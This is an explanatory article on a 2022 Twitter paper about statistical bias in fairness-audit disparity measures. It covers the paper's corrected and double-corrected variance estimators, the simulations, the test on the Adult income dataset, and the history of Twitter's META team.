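# "De-biasing 'bias' measurement": the 2022 Twitter paper on measuring disparities between groups

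## The paper, its authors and the problem it addresses

Software that screens job applicants, filters spam or predicts reoffending often works better for some social groups than for others. Algorithmic fairness is the research field that studies these differences, and a fairness audit checks a particular system for them. An auditor typically measures how well the system works for each group, then combines the results into one figure for how unequal they are. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), by Kristian Lum, Yunfeng Zhang and Amanda Bower, examines how far that figure can be trusted.

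The authors, all then at Twitter, collected the summary measures of disparity used in research papers and audit software and found that every one comes out too high on average. An auditor has only a sample of cases from each group, so the measured rates vary by chance around the true ones, especially in small groups, and the usual measures count that variation as inequality. A model that works equally well for everybody can therefore look unequal, and it tends to look worse the more finely the auditor divides people up. The authors proposed a corrected estimate of the variance between groups, with an interval to express the remaining uncertainty.

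If an audit overstates the disparity between groups, a company may retrain its model under unnecessary fairness constraints. Lum and colleagues expect such retraining to make the model less useful for every group. Some analysts leave small groups out of the audit because estimates for them are noisy, but this excludes people who may already be marginalized.

### Two senses of "bias"

The title uses "bias" in two senses. In writing about AI, a "biased" model is usually one that performs differently for different groups, for example by race or gender, which is less ambiguously called group disparity. In statistics, bias is a property of estimators, which are rules for estimating an unknown quantity from data. An estimator is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the true value. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams too high on average is biased even if its readings are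 consistent, but a scale whose readings vary is unbiased if they average out to the true weight. Lum and colleagues found that the standard measures of group disparity are statistically biased.

In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on its AI guidance, Twitter complained that the many meanings of "bias" had led to unproductive arguments. It gave the example of models that score criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. After reports of racial disparities in one such model, its defenders answered that the scores merely reflected higher arrest rates for Black people. Civil rights groups did not accept existing arrest patterns as a justification, so the two sides were arguing about different things. Twitter called the groups' concern "societal bias", meaning that a model may accurately reproduce an unjust world. Correcting for sampling noise does not address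 that problem.

### Rates within one group

The raw material of an audit is a table of counts for each group. Suppose a spam filter has processed 100 messages by authors in one age group, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as spam | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really spam | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really legitimate | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Four rates come up again and again in the fairness literature, and all of them can be read off this table.

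- The selection rate is the share of all cases that the model marks as positive, here 23 of 100, or 23%. For hiring software it would be the share of applicants whom the software puts forward.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right: 15 plus 72 out of 100, or 87%.
- The true positive rate is the share of really positive cases that the model marks as positive: 15 of 20, or 75%.
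- The false positive rate is the share of really negative cases that the model wrongly marks as positive: 8 of 80, or 10%.

In Section 3 of the paper, Lum and colleagues mistakenly describe the false positive rate as the share of truly positive cases that are classified as negative. That is the false negative rate, which in the table is 5 of 20, or 25%. The error doesn't affect the mathematics, because both rates are simple proportions and the same formulas apply to both.

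Whichever rate the auditor picks and computes separately for each group is what Lum and colleagues call the base metric.

### True rates and observed rates

The 87% in the example is an observed group rate. It comes from 100 particular messages, and another 100 by people of the same age would have given a slightly different number. The true group rate is the value around which such results would vary if fresh samples were drawn repeatedly. The auditor cares about the true rate, because the model will handle messages outside the test set, but has only the observed rate.

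How far apart the two are likely to be depends on the size of the group. Lum and colleagues treat each case as an independent trial with a fixed chance of success, like the toss of a weighted coin, so that the number of successes in a group follows a binomial distribution. The sampling variance of the observed rate, meaning how much it would vary from sample to sample, is then

sampling variance = rate × (1 − rate) / group size

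and its square root is the standard error. For a true accuracy of 80%, a group of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. In a group of 50 it is 5.7 points, and in a group of 10 it is 12.6. Two groups of 10 for which the model works equally well can thus easily show accuracies 20 points apart.

"Group size" in the formula means the number of cases in the rate's denominator, which is often much smaller than the number of people or messages in the group. In the spam table, accuracy is calculated from all 100 messages and has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The true positive rate is calculated from only the 20 real spam messages and has a standard error of about 9.7 points. An audit may therefore have plenty of data for one base metric and very little for another on the same test set.

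Another practical problem is that the formula requires the true rate, which is unknown, so Lum and colleagues use the observed rate instead. This makes little difference for groups of reasonable size, but it fails when a group has only one member. The observed accuracy is then either 0% or 100%, and the formula gives a sampling variance of zero, even though a single case leaves the true rate very uncertain. Lum and colleagues note that in the Adult income dataset, a standard test bed for fairness research that draws on US census records, many groups formed by combining race with ten-year age bands contain only one person.

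### Why auditors want a single number

Researchers don't need a summary measure to compare two or three large groups. Lum and colleagues point to three well-known findings: racial disparities in the false positive rates of a model that predicts reoffending, differences by race and gender in the accuracy of software that classifies faces as male or female, and racial disparities in where predictive software sends the police. In each case the researchers could compare the groups' results directly and see that the gap was plainly too large. Sampling noise doesn't threaten findings like these. Much of the research literature also assumes just two groups, one privileged and one not, so a simple difference between two rates is enough.

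The paper illustrates the problem with a harder case. A practitioner has to choose between three hypothetical spam classifiers and has a bar chart of each one's accuracy, broken down by the age of the text's author and by the text's language. With 15 age groups and 40 languages, the chart has 55 bars per model, or 165 in all. The practitioner wants to know which model is the most even-handed across ages, whether any of them is even-handed enough to use, and whether a given model has more of a problem with age or with language. These questions are hard to answer by looking at the chart. A team that trains neural networks with many different settings may have hundreds or thousands of candidates, and a chart of a thousand models would need 55,000 bars.

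So the practitioner needs a further calculation that turns the list of group rates into one number for how much they differ. Lum and colleagues call this a meta-metric, because it is a metric computed on the results of another metric. Many are possible. If accuracy is 90% in one group, 85% in a second and 80% in a third, three reasonable choices are the gap between best and worst (10 percentage points), the average distance from the mean (about 3.3 points) and the variance of the three rates (0.0025).

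Auditors make a mistake when they calculate a meta-metric from observed rates and treat the result as its value for the true rates. The meta-metric's statistical bias is the average difference between these two values. If this bias were the same for every model and every way of grouping people, auditors could still rank the options correctly. But it varies with group sizes, so a comparison between age and language can be wrong even when the model's true disparities are the same for both.

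Auditors also have good reason to look at small groups. A model may look fair by race and by gender but still fail Black women, and auditors can detect this only by examining intersectional groups, which combine several attributes. Each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups. In the Adult dataset, which has nearly 49,000 records, some groups formed by race and gender alone have fewer than 50 members.

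### Twitter's META team

The paper lists its authors' affiliation only as "Twitter Inc." Lum and Bower worked on the company's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's parent company). Lum was a senior staff researcher there, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute. She had earlier been lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and she is a founding member of the executive committee of the conference that published the paper. Bower was a machine learning researcher who worked on recommender systems and measuring algorithmic bias. It is less certain which team Zhang worked on. A recruiting directory page, Weekday's *Yunfeng Zhang*, lists him as a senior machine learning engineer at Twitter from 2021 to 2022, after six years at IBM, but doesn't name his team.

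In 2021, Twitter presented META as the group leading its company-wide Responsible ML programme. META's engineers, researchers and data scientists were to look for unintended harms in Twitter's algorithms and help decide which to tackle first. Under Rumman Chowdhury, the team worked unusually openly. Twitter published evidence that its ranking algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries, and it paid outsiders to find bias in its image-cropping software, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Platformer also warned in that article that such teams are fragile.

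Lum, Zhang and Bower posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 11 May 2022 and a revised version on 29 June. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main venue for this kind of research, included the paper in its meeting in Seoul from 21 to 24 June. They also made their code public in Twitter's repository *Double Corrected Variance Estimator*, which has an R script that reproduces the paper's results.

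Twitter dismantled META soon after Elon Musk took over the company at the end of October 2022. Eight days into his ownership, it had laid off roughly half of its 7,500 employees, as Capelouto (2022) reported in *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say*. A former engineering manager said that the team working on ethical AI and algorithmic transparency was gone. "The entire META team minus one was let go," Lum wrote in a post that Gizmodo (2022) reproduced. The team had expected the cuts and rushed out months of research in the weeks before the takeover, according to Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. The paper on measurement had already appeared that spring.

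### Measuring inequality without demographic labels

The paper assumes throughout that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Companies often do not know this, because they avoid collecting such data for privacy reasons or because the law forbids it. META had another approach for that situation, which Lum and Bower also worked on. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich 2022) describes how the team applied measures of income inequality from economics, such as the Gini coefficient and the share held by the top 1%, to attention on Twitter. The top 1% of users received almost 80% of all impressions (views of their tweets).

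Such a figure cannot show whether the people with more and the people with less belong to different social groups. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, give a toy example with six people in two groups. If two of them swap what they have, the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25 while the disparity between the groups falls to zero. To test whether the two kinds of measure move together in practice, Ghosh and colleagues, including Lum, analysed 269 million tweets from 2021 by some 175,000 users whom earlier researchers had matched to US voter records. From day to day, overall inequality in likes and retweets mostly rose and fell with the average disparity between groups. The rank correlation reached 0.61 for single attributes such as age and 0.78 for pairs of attributes, but it was weaker when they compared only the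 best-off and worst-off groups.

Some of the higher correlation for pairs of attributes may be noise, a problem Lum, Zhang and Bower had warned about two years earlier. Ghosh and colleagues calculated the disparity directly from observed group averages, without allowing for sampling variance, and pairs of attributes make for smaller groups. On a day when a handful of tweets gets most of the attention, the averages of small groups vary more, and this alone would raise both measures at once.

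## Simulated groups: why the usual summaries overstate disparity

Lum and colleagues found five meta-metrics in research papers and fairness software. They added a sixth, the variance, which they had not seen anyone use for this purpose but which is easier to work with mathematically. In the table, K is the number of groups, Yₖ is the observed rate in group k, Ȳ is the plain average of the K rates, abs() drops any minus sign, and Σ adds up over all groups. The last column applies each formula to the earlier example of three groups with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%.

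| Meta-metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | max Yₖ − min Yₖ | 0.10 |
| Max-min ratio | max Yₖ / min Yₖ | 1.125 |
| Maximum absolute difference | max abs(Yₖ − Ȳ) | 0.05 |
| Mean absolute deviation | (1/K) Σ abs(Yₖ − Ȳ) | 0.033 |
| Variance | (1/(K − 1)) Σ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² | 0.0025 |
| Generalized entropy index | (1/(Kα(α − 1))) Σ [(Yₖ/Ȳ)^α − 1] | 0.0012 (α = 2) |

The α in the last formula is a constant that the user chooses (any value except 0 and 1).

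### Who uses which measure

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, calculates both the max-min difference and the ratio. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) proposed the ratio as a worst-case measure for intersectional groups in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*. Both the toolkit and the paper divide the smallest rate by the largest, the reverse of the formula in the table. A value of 1 still means equality, but a larger disparity gives a lower value, and noise usually lowers the result.

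A ratio can depend on very few cases. In an example by Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam has a false negative rate of 0.2398% for Asian women and 6.5% for Black men, a ratio of about 0.04. A single error among 417 candidates would give a rate of 0.2398%. If that was the case, one more error would have left white women with the lowest rate and raised the ratio by more than half, to about 0.06.

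Two papers use modified versions of the maximum absolute difference. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) measures each group's distance from the rate for the whole population, which gives large groups more weight than the plain average Ȳ does. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) also multiplies each distance by the group's share of the population, so a gap of 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as only 0.2 points. Kearns and colleagues considered it necessary for statistical estimation to discount very small groups in this way.

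The mean absolute deviation comes from an earlier paper by Johndrow and Lum, *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), in which they were trying to make predictions of re-arrest independent of race. The generalized entropy index is a measure of income inequality that Speicher, Heidari and colleagues borrowed from economics in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018). IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 uses the index, and so does LinkedIn's, which Vasudevan presented in *LiFT* (2020).

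### Why the errors do not cancel

All six measures take their lowest possible value (1 for the ratio, zero for the others) when every group has the same rate. If a model works equally well for every group, chance errors in the observed rates can therefore only raise the result. Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel these errors, because no sample can give a result below the true value.

When the true rates differ, noise sometimes narrows the observed gap between groups and sometimes widens it, but on average it widens it. Suppose one group's true accuracy is 1 point above the average, and its measured accuracy is either 4 points above or 2 points below, equally often. The signed differences average +1, which is correct. But if the auditor ignores the signs, the differences are 4 and 2, which average 3.

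Jensen's inequality is the general form of this. For any function whose graph is V-shaped or curves upwards, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. Lum and colleagues apply it to each group's term in the mean absolute deviation. With E for the average over repeated samples, μₖ for the true rate in group k and μ̄ for the mean of the true rates:

E[(1/K) Σ abs(Yₖ − Ȳ)] > (1/K) Σ abs(E[Yₖ − Ȳ]) = (1/K) Σ abs(μₖ − μ̄)

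The left side is the disparity auditors measure on average, and the right side is the true disparity. The excess is tiny if the groups lie so far from the average that noise rarely moves one to the other side, and it is largest when the true disparities are small.

Lum and colleagues say that a similar argument works for the maximum absolute difference, and they proved the result for the variance separately. Lum's slides for an August 2022 talk, which appear in the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), list the same three measures as mathematically settled. The paper relies on simulation for the max-min difference, the max-min ratio and the generalized entropy index.

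There is also a short proof for the max-min difference, though the paper doesn't give it. The highest observed rate is always at least as high as the observed rate of the truly best group, so on average it is no lower than the best true rate. By the same reasoning, the lowest observed rate is on average no higher than the worst true rate. The observed gap is therefore, on average, at least as wide as the true gap. Speicher and colleagues note that the entropy index with α = 2 equals half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), so it is little more than a rescaled variance and should behave like one.

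### How large the excess is for the variance

Lum and colleagues derive the exact size of the excess for the variance, writing σₖ² for the sampling variance of group k. They assume only that each observed rate is correct on average and that the errors in different groups are independent.

1. Expanding the squares gives Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² = ΣYₖ² − KȲ².
2. The average square of a random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so E[Yₖ²] = μₖ² + σₖ².
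3. Ȳ is the mean of K independent rates, so its variance is Σσₖ²/K², and E[Ȳ²] = μ̄² + Σσₖ²/K².
4. Substituting these into the first line gives an expected sum of squares of Σ(μₖ − μ̄)² + ((K − 1)/K) Σσₖ².
5. Dividing by K − 1 gives the result:

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σσₖ²

The last term is the average sampling variance of the groups. Adding more groups of the same size does not reduce it, but auditors can estimate it from their data and subtract it, which is the idea behind the paper's correction.

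### Differences between two groups named in advance

A signed difference between two groups does not have this upward bias if the auditor picked the groups before looking at the data. For example, the observed difference in the model's accuracy between men and women is noisy but correct on average, because positive and negative errors cancel.

Noise can still reverse the direction of a measured gap. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes experiments in which classifiers that predict people's occupations were trained on samples of different sizes. For surgeons, the gender gap in true positive rates was negative in most of the small samples but positive in some. When trained on the smallest samples, of 10,000 observations, the classifier labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons. Some of the variation probably came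 from retraining the classifier on different data, which Lum and colleagues exclude by treating the model as fixed.

Taking the absolute value of the difference brings back the upward bias. With 50 people in each group and a true accuracy of 80% in both, the signed difference in measured accuracy averages zero, but the absolute difference averages about 6 percentage points. Picking the best and worst groups after seeing the results also biases the difference upward.

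### The simulation

To test all six meta-metrics, Lum and colleagues simulated about 5,000 people and divided them evenly into 5 to 150 groups, so group sizes ranged from 1,000 people down to 33. The groups' true rates were evenly spaced from a lower bound to 0.9. The researchers tried several lower bounds, including 0.9, at which the model works equally well for every group. For each setting, they drew random results 1,000 times and averaged the difference between each meta-metric's value for the observed rates and its value for the true rates.

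Every measure came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups.

The simulation fixes the number of cases behind each rate, which makes it simpler than real audits of small groups. This works for accuracy, but the denominator of the true positive rate is the number of truly positive cases in a group, which varies from sample to sample and can be zero. If one message in five is spam, a group of 10 messages has about an 11% chance of containing no spam, in which case the true positive rate is undefined. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) counts how often such undefined values can occur for 21 metrics. It also shows that in small samples, adding even one case can make the distribution of possible scores change abruptly.

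### Age and language

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% for everyone, and an auditor divides 5,000 people evenly into groups. The true variance between groups and the true gap between the best and worst groups are both zero. The figures below are calculated from the formula for the variance and are not results from the paper, which only describes this case. The last column treats the errors as normally distributed.

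| Groups | People per group | Expected observed variance | Corresponding spread | Expected max-min gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.00032 | 1.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 15 | 333 | 0.00048 | 2.2 points | 7.6 points |
| 40 | 125 | 0.00128 | 3.6 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0032 | 5.7 points | 28 points |

With 100 groups, the auditor should expect the model to look 28 points more accurate for one group than for another, even though it treats them all alike. The gap widens as the number of groups grows because each group's rate is noisier and there are more chances for one to be extreme.

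The middle rows match the paper's spam classifier example, with 15 age groups and 40 languages. An auditor comparing the two would find almost three times as much variance between languages as between age groups and might focus the company's effort on languages, even though the only real difference is that there are more of them. Lum and colleagues make the same point with 10 and 100 groups, and note that it holds for all six measures, whether the model has no true disparities or equally large ones on both attributes.

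Comparing models on the same groups is safer but can still mislead, because sampling variance also depends on the rate itself and is largest near 50%. With 100 groups of 50, a model that is 95% accurate for every group has an expected observed variance of 0.00095, against 0.0032 for the model that is 80% accurate for every group. The less accurate model looks more than three times as unequal, even though neither has any disparity.

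### Uneven groups

The excess grows steadily with the number of groups because the simulation splits the data evenly among them, as Lum and colleagues point out. An attribute with a few uneven groups may have a larger excess than one with many even groups, because the excess is an unweighted average of the groups' sampling variances and a single tiny group can dominate it.

If the same 5,000 people, with the same 80% accuracy, are split into four groups of nearly 1,250 and one group of 10, the excess in the variance is about 0.0033, slightly more than with 100 equal groups. But the expected max-min gap is only about 11 points, well below the 28 points for 100 groups. So an auditor cannot tell from the number of groups alone which attribute will look worse, and the answer may depend on the meta-metric.

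Weighting the variance by group size reduces the excess from 0.0033 to about 0.00013, because the group of 10 then has little effect on the result. A real failure affecting those 10 people would also have little effect on it. Speicher and colleagues' original index uses this weighting by counting each person once, whereas the version in Lum and colleagues' list counts each group once.

Weighting doesn't remove the dependence on the number of groups. Speicher and colleagues proved that splitting groups further can never lower the between-group part of their index. If the auditor keeps splitting until each person is a separate group, that part accounts for all the inequality between individuals. They present this as a useful link between group fairness and individual fairness. But if the true rates are all equal, as in the examples here, any increase in the between-group part from splitting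 is sampling noise.

### What can go wrong in practice

Lum and colleagues worry mainly that exaggerated figures will lead to needless retraining that reduces accuracy. They argue this from the statistics and don't document a case in which it happened. They also warn that false comparisons, such as the one between age and language, could direct attention to the wrong attribute.

Researchers also leave small groups out. Speicher and colleagues removed two racial categories, American Indian and "Other", from the Adult income data because each made up less than 1% of the records. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software also allow small groups to be excluded. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan describe how practitioners instead merge small minorities into one general "protected" category. The merged group is large enough to give a stable rate, but a model can fail one of the minorities in it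 with little effect on the average.

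## Correcting the estimate, and a test on census income data

Because sampling noise inflates the observed variance by the groups' average sampling variance, Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of that average:

corrected estimate = observed variance of the group rates − (1/K) Σ σ̂ₖ²

The hat on σ̂ₖ² marks it as an estimate, calculated here as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, where nₖ is the number of cases used to calculate the rate. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it uses the observed rate in place of the true one.

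In the earlier example of 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is 80% accurate for everyone, the observed variance averages 0.0032 and the plug-in estimates average 0.00314. Subtracting the second from the first leaves about 0.00006, which cuts the apparent spread from 5.7 percentage points to 0.8.

### A formula from the study of experiments

The correction is much older than fairness research. Lum and colleagues trace it to William Cochran's 1954 work on combining the results of different experiments, and to a 1985 textbook by Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin that made it popular in meta-analysis, which pools separate studies of the same question. Trials of a drug report different effects partly because each has a limited number of patients. The between-study variance is the variation that remains after allowing for this. In an audit, each group corresponds to a study, and its observed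 rate to the measured effect.

The subtraction gives a negative result when the observed rates lie closer together than expected from their sampling variances. A variance cannot be negative, so Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice in meta-analysis and replace negative results with zero.

This truncation brings back a small upward bias, because it removes errors below zero but keeps those above the true value. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 estimators in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* and noted that truncation is needed more often when there are few studies or their sampling variances are large. Simulations of a related estimator in *Paule‐Mandel estimators for network meta‐analysis with random inconsistency effects* mostly showed the same slight upward bias.

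With 100 groups of 50, the untruncated estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.00045 and is negative in nearly half of all samples. After truncation it averages about 0.0002, a small fraction of the original 0.0032. With only 5 groups of 50, the truncated estimate averages about 0.0009, which is more than a quarter of the original excess.

### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

A single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. Lum and colleagues wanted an interval that auditors could calculate without special software, and they chose the percentile bootstrap. For each group of n cases, the computer draws n cases at random from that group, replacing each one before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the group rates and the variance between them. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

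When the researchers applied this procedure to their corrected estimate, the intervals lay far above the true variance because resampling adds a second source of noise. Suppose the model's true accuracy for a group is 80%, but the sample shows 84%. The resampled rates then vary around 84%, so they contain the original 4-point error as well as new errors from the resampling. The corrected estimate allows for only one of these two sources of noise.

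Lum and colleagues calculate the combined variance for one group. Here, μ is the true rate, Y is the observed rate and Y* is the rate in a bootstrap sample.

1. For a given Y, the resampled rate Y* averages Y and has variance Y(1 − Y)/n.
2. The total variance of Y* is the average of that resampling variance plus the variance of Y itself.
3. The average of Y² is μ² + μ(1 − μ)/n, so the average of Y(1 − Y)/n is μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n².
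4. The variance of Y is μ(1 − μ)/n. Adding the two parts gives:

variance of Y* = 2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

Except in very small groups, this is almost twice the original sampling variance. The double-corrected estimate subtracts all of it, again with plug-in values:

double-corrected estimate = variance of the resampled rates − (1/K) Σ [2Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ − Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ²]

The bootstrap distribution of the double-corrected estimate centres near the corrected estimate from the original sample. On average, resampling adds one plug-in sampling variance to the observed variance and the double correction subtracts roughly two, so together they subtract about one. In groups of 50, the centre is above the corrected estimate by about 6% of the average sampling variance.

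The table gives the average results for the 100 groups of 50, calculated from these formulas before truncation. The true value is zero throughout.

| Estimate | Original sample | Bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.00320 | 0.00634 |
| Corrected | 0.00006 | 0.00326 |
| Double-corrected | not applicable | 0.00025 |

Lum and colleagues call their double-corrected estimator novel, but researchers in educational testing had met the same problem decades earlier, when they wanted to separate variation between test-takers from variation between questions. In *The Bootstrap and Other Procedures for Examining the Variability of Estimated Variance Components*, Brennan, Harris and Hanson (1987) warned that resampling with replacement was likely to inflate estimates of this variation, especially when a test had few questions.

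Brennan (2006), in *Unbiased Estimates of Variance Components with Bootstrap Procedures*, derived the size of the inflation by counting. The variance of an average of n draws depends on how many of the n² pairs of draws involve the same item. Without resampling, only the n pairs that match a draw with itself do. With resampling, each of the other n(n − 1) pairs has a 1-in-n chance of being the same item twice, which adds n − 1 matches. The total rises from n to 2n − 1, so the variance grows by a factor of (2n − 1)/n. Multiplying μ(1 − μ)/n by this factor gives the formula in the Twitter paper. Brennan's derivation doesn't require yes-or-no outcomes, so the same factor applies to a base metric such as average error.

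### Coverage in four scenarios

To test the intervals, Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups. Either every group had 50 members or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90. True performance was either 80% in every group or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, which gives a true variance of 0.055. When both size and performance varied, the smallest groups had the lowest performance. The researchers repeated each scenario 1,000 times and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

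| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros for the uncorrected estimate were inevitable because it equals zero only if all 100 resampled rates are identical. That practically never happens, so the interval always lies above a true variance of zero. The corrected estimate could in principle reach zero, but in groups of 50 its bootstrap distribution centres near 0.0033 with a standard deviation of about 0.0008.

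A rough calculation also reproduces the figures for equal sizes and unequal performance. The average sampling variance in that case is 0.0039, about one and a half times the standard error of the estimated variance. The corrected intervals omit one subtraction of this amount, which makes them one and a half standard errors too high, so they should still contain the true value about two times in three. The uncorrected intervals are three standard errors too high and should contain it about one time in six.

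When performance is equal across groups, the true variance is zero, and the double-corrected intervals contain it more than 95% of the time. A 95% interval can ordinarily miss by lying entirely above the true value or entirely below it. These intervals are truncated at zero, so none can lie below the true value. This removes half of the misses, so coverage should be about 97.5%.

The rest of the surplus comes from the width of the intervals. If all true rates are equal, the bootstrap results vary about 1.7 times as much as the corrected estimate does from sample to sample, because resampling adds noise to rates that are already noisy. Intervals this wide seldom lead to a false alarm, but they also make a small real disparity harder to detect. Veroniki and colleagues describe similar behaviour in meta-analysis, where two common types of interval cover the true value far more than 95% of the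 time if the studies don't really differ.

The 93.0% in the last row is a slight but probably real shortfall. If the true coverage were 95%, a result this low would be unlikely in 1,000 repetitions.

### How far the estimate is unbiased

In their abstract, Lum and colleagues say the double-corrected estimator gives unbiased estimates. In the body of the paper, they say the untruncated corrected estimate is unbiased if unbiased estimates of the standard errors are available, a condition for which they cite Viechtbauer's *Bias and Efficiency of Meta-Analytic Variance Estimators in the Random-Effects Model* (2005). Strictly, the estimates of the squared standard errors (the sampling variances) have to be unbiased.

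The plug-in formula does not meet the condition. The calculation is not in the paper, but it needs only the third step of the derivation above:

average of Y(1 − Y)/n = [μ(1 − μ)/n] × (n − 1)/n

The plug-in estimate is therefore too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The double correction uses resampled rates, which are on average even closer to 0% or 100%, so it falls short by more. The next table shows how much of a group's sampling variance remains in each estimate on average, before truncation.

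| Cases in the group | Left in the corrected estimate | Left in the double-corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 65% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The error hardly matters for groups of 50. Even in the simulation with groups of 10 to 90, only about 4% of the excess remains in the corrected estimate when all groups perform equally. This is why the estimates in the paper's charts appear to centre on the true value.

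A group of one person gets no correction, because its plug-in variance is always zero and every bootstrap sample contains the same person. Suppose an audit covers four very large groups and one group of one person, and the model is 80% accurate for all of them. The corrected estimate is then about 0.008 if the model gets that person right and about 0.128 if it gets them wrong. Weighted by the 80% and 20% chances of those outcomes, the average is 0.032, equivalent to a spread of 18 points, although there is no disparity.

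For groups of two or more, dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the plug-in estimate unbiased. Sampling variance can't be estimated from a single case, so for one-person groups the auditor must use outside information, merge the group with another or leave it out. Lum and colleagues hoped auditors would not have to leave groups out.

Auditors who want a result in percentage points have to take the square root of the variance estimate. Even when that estimate is unbiased, its square root is too low on average, because the square root function is concave (Jensen's inequality).

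### The Adult income data

Lum and colleagues then tried the method on the Adult dataset, whose 48,842 records date from 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a model on a random 70% of the records and tested it on the other 30%. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors of those before it. It correctly classified 87.3% of the test set.

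They compared its performance across 5 racial groups, 8 ten-year age groups and the 40 intersections of the two. The groups varied widely in size. White people made up 86% of the test set, while the group labelled American Indian and Eskimo made up 0.9%, or roughly 130 people. Age groups ranged from 27% of the test set, for people aged 26 to 35, down to 0.1%, or about 15 people, for those aged 86 to 95.

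The researchers calculated uncorrected and double-corrected intervals for the selection rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate. They published the intervals as a chart without numerical values, though Twitter's code repository includes a notebook for reproducing them. The two methods differed most for the true positive rate. By race and by age, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero and the double-corrected intervals included it. An auditor using the uncorrected intervals would have been confident that the model missed high earners more often in some groups than in others. With the double-corrected intervals, the auditor couldn't rule out that the true rates were all equal. (The paper's last sentence on the example refers to "false positives", apparently by mistake.)

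It makes sense that the true positive rate was the most affected, because only people who really earn more than $50,000 count towards it, and they make up about a quarter of the dataset. If that share is the same among the oldest people, their true positive rate depends on three or four individuals.

The contrast between the intervals is less informative than it looks. As the simulation showed, an uncorrected interval excludes zero for practically any model, including one that treats every group alike, so the uncorrected result was never evidence of a disparity. But an interval that contains zero isn't evidence of equality either. An interval from 0 to 0.01, for example, would be compatible with no disparity and also with a spread of 10 points between racial groups, so the upper end matters at least as much as the lower one.

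The example also uses a single model and a single random split, and a different split would put different people in the smallest groups. The simulations had 100 groups, so they don't show how well the intervals work with 5 or 8. Some of the 40 intersections are tiny, and some of those with only one person must have had that person assigned to the training set. Lum and colleagues don't explain how they treated intersections with no high earners in the test set, where the true positive rate is undefined.

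### Other estimators and intervals

Lum and colleagues recommend comparing their method with others from meta-analysis in simulations that resemble fairness audits. They single out restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the between-group variance that best explains the observed rates, while accounting for their mean also being an estimate. Another candidate is the Paule-Mandel method, which adjusts the between-group variance until the observed rates are as spread out as that value predicts.

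The choice of estimator can change the conclusion. On one of Viechtbauer's example datasets, the Hedges and Olkin formula gives a between-study variance of 0.000, which an auditor would report as no disparity, whereas restricted maximum likelihood gives 0.016, according to the website of The metafor Package, a meta-analysis program.

Veroniki and colleagues found that the Hedges and Olkin formula performs well with at least 30 studies that differ substantially, but that its results tend to vary more than those of its rivals. They favoured Paule-Mandel for yes-or-no outcomes, which include most of the base metrics in fairness audits. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review from June 2026, also describes Paule-Mandel and restricted maximum likelihood as often more accurate when samples are small or studies differ widely. *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index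 of meta-analyses* (2025) points out that restricted maximum likelihood sometimes fails to produce an answer.

These alternatives give more weight to studies with small sampling variances, which are generally the large ones. That is reasonable if every study provides evidence about the same underlying variation. In an audit, however, giving large groups more weight may hide a failure that affects only a small group. Lum and colleagues' formula weights every group equally, which keeps such failures visible but makes the results noisier.

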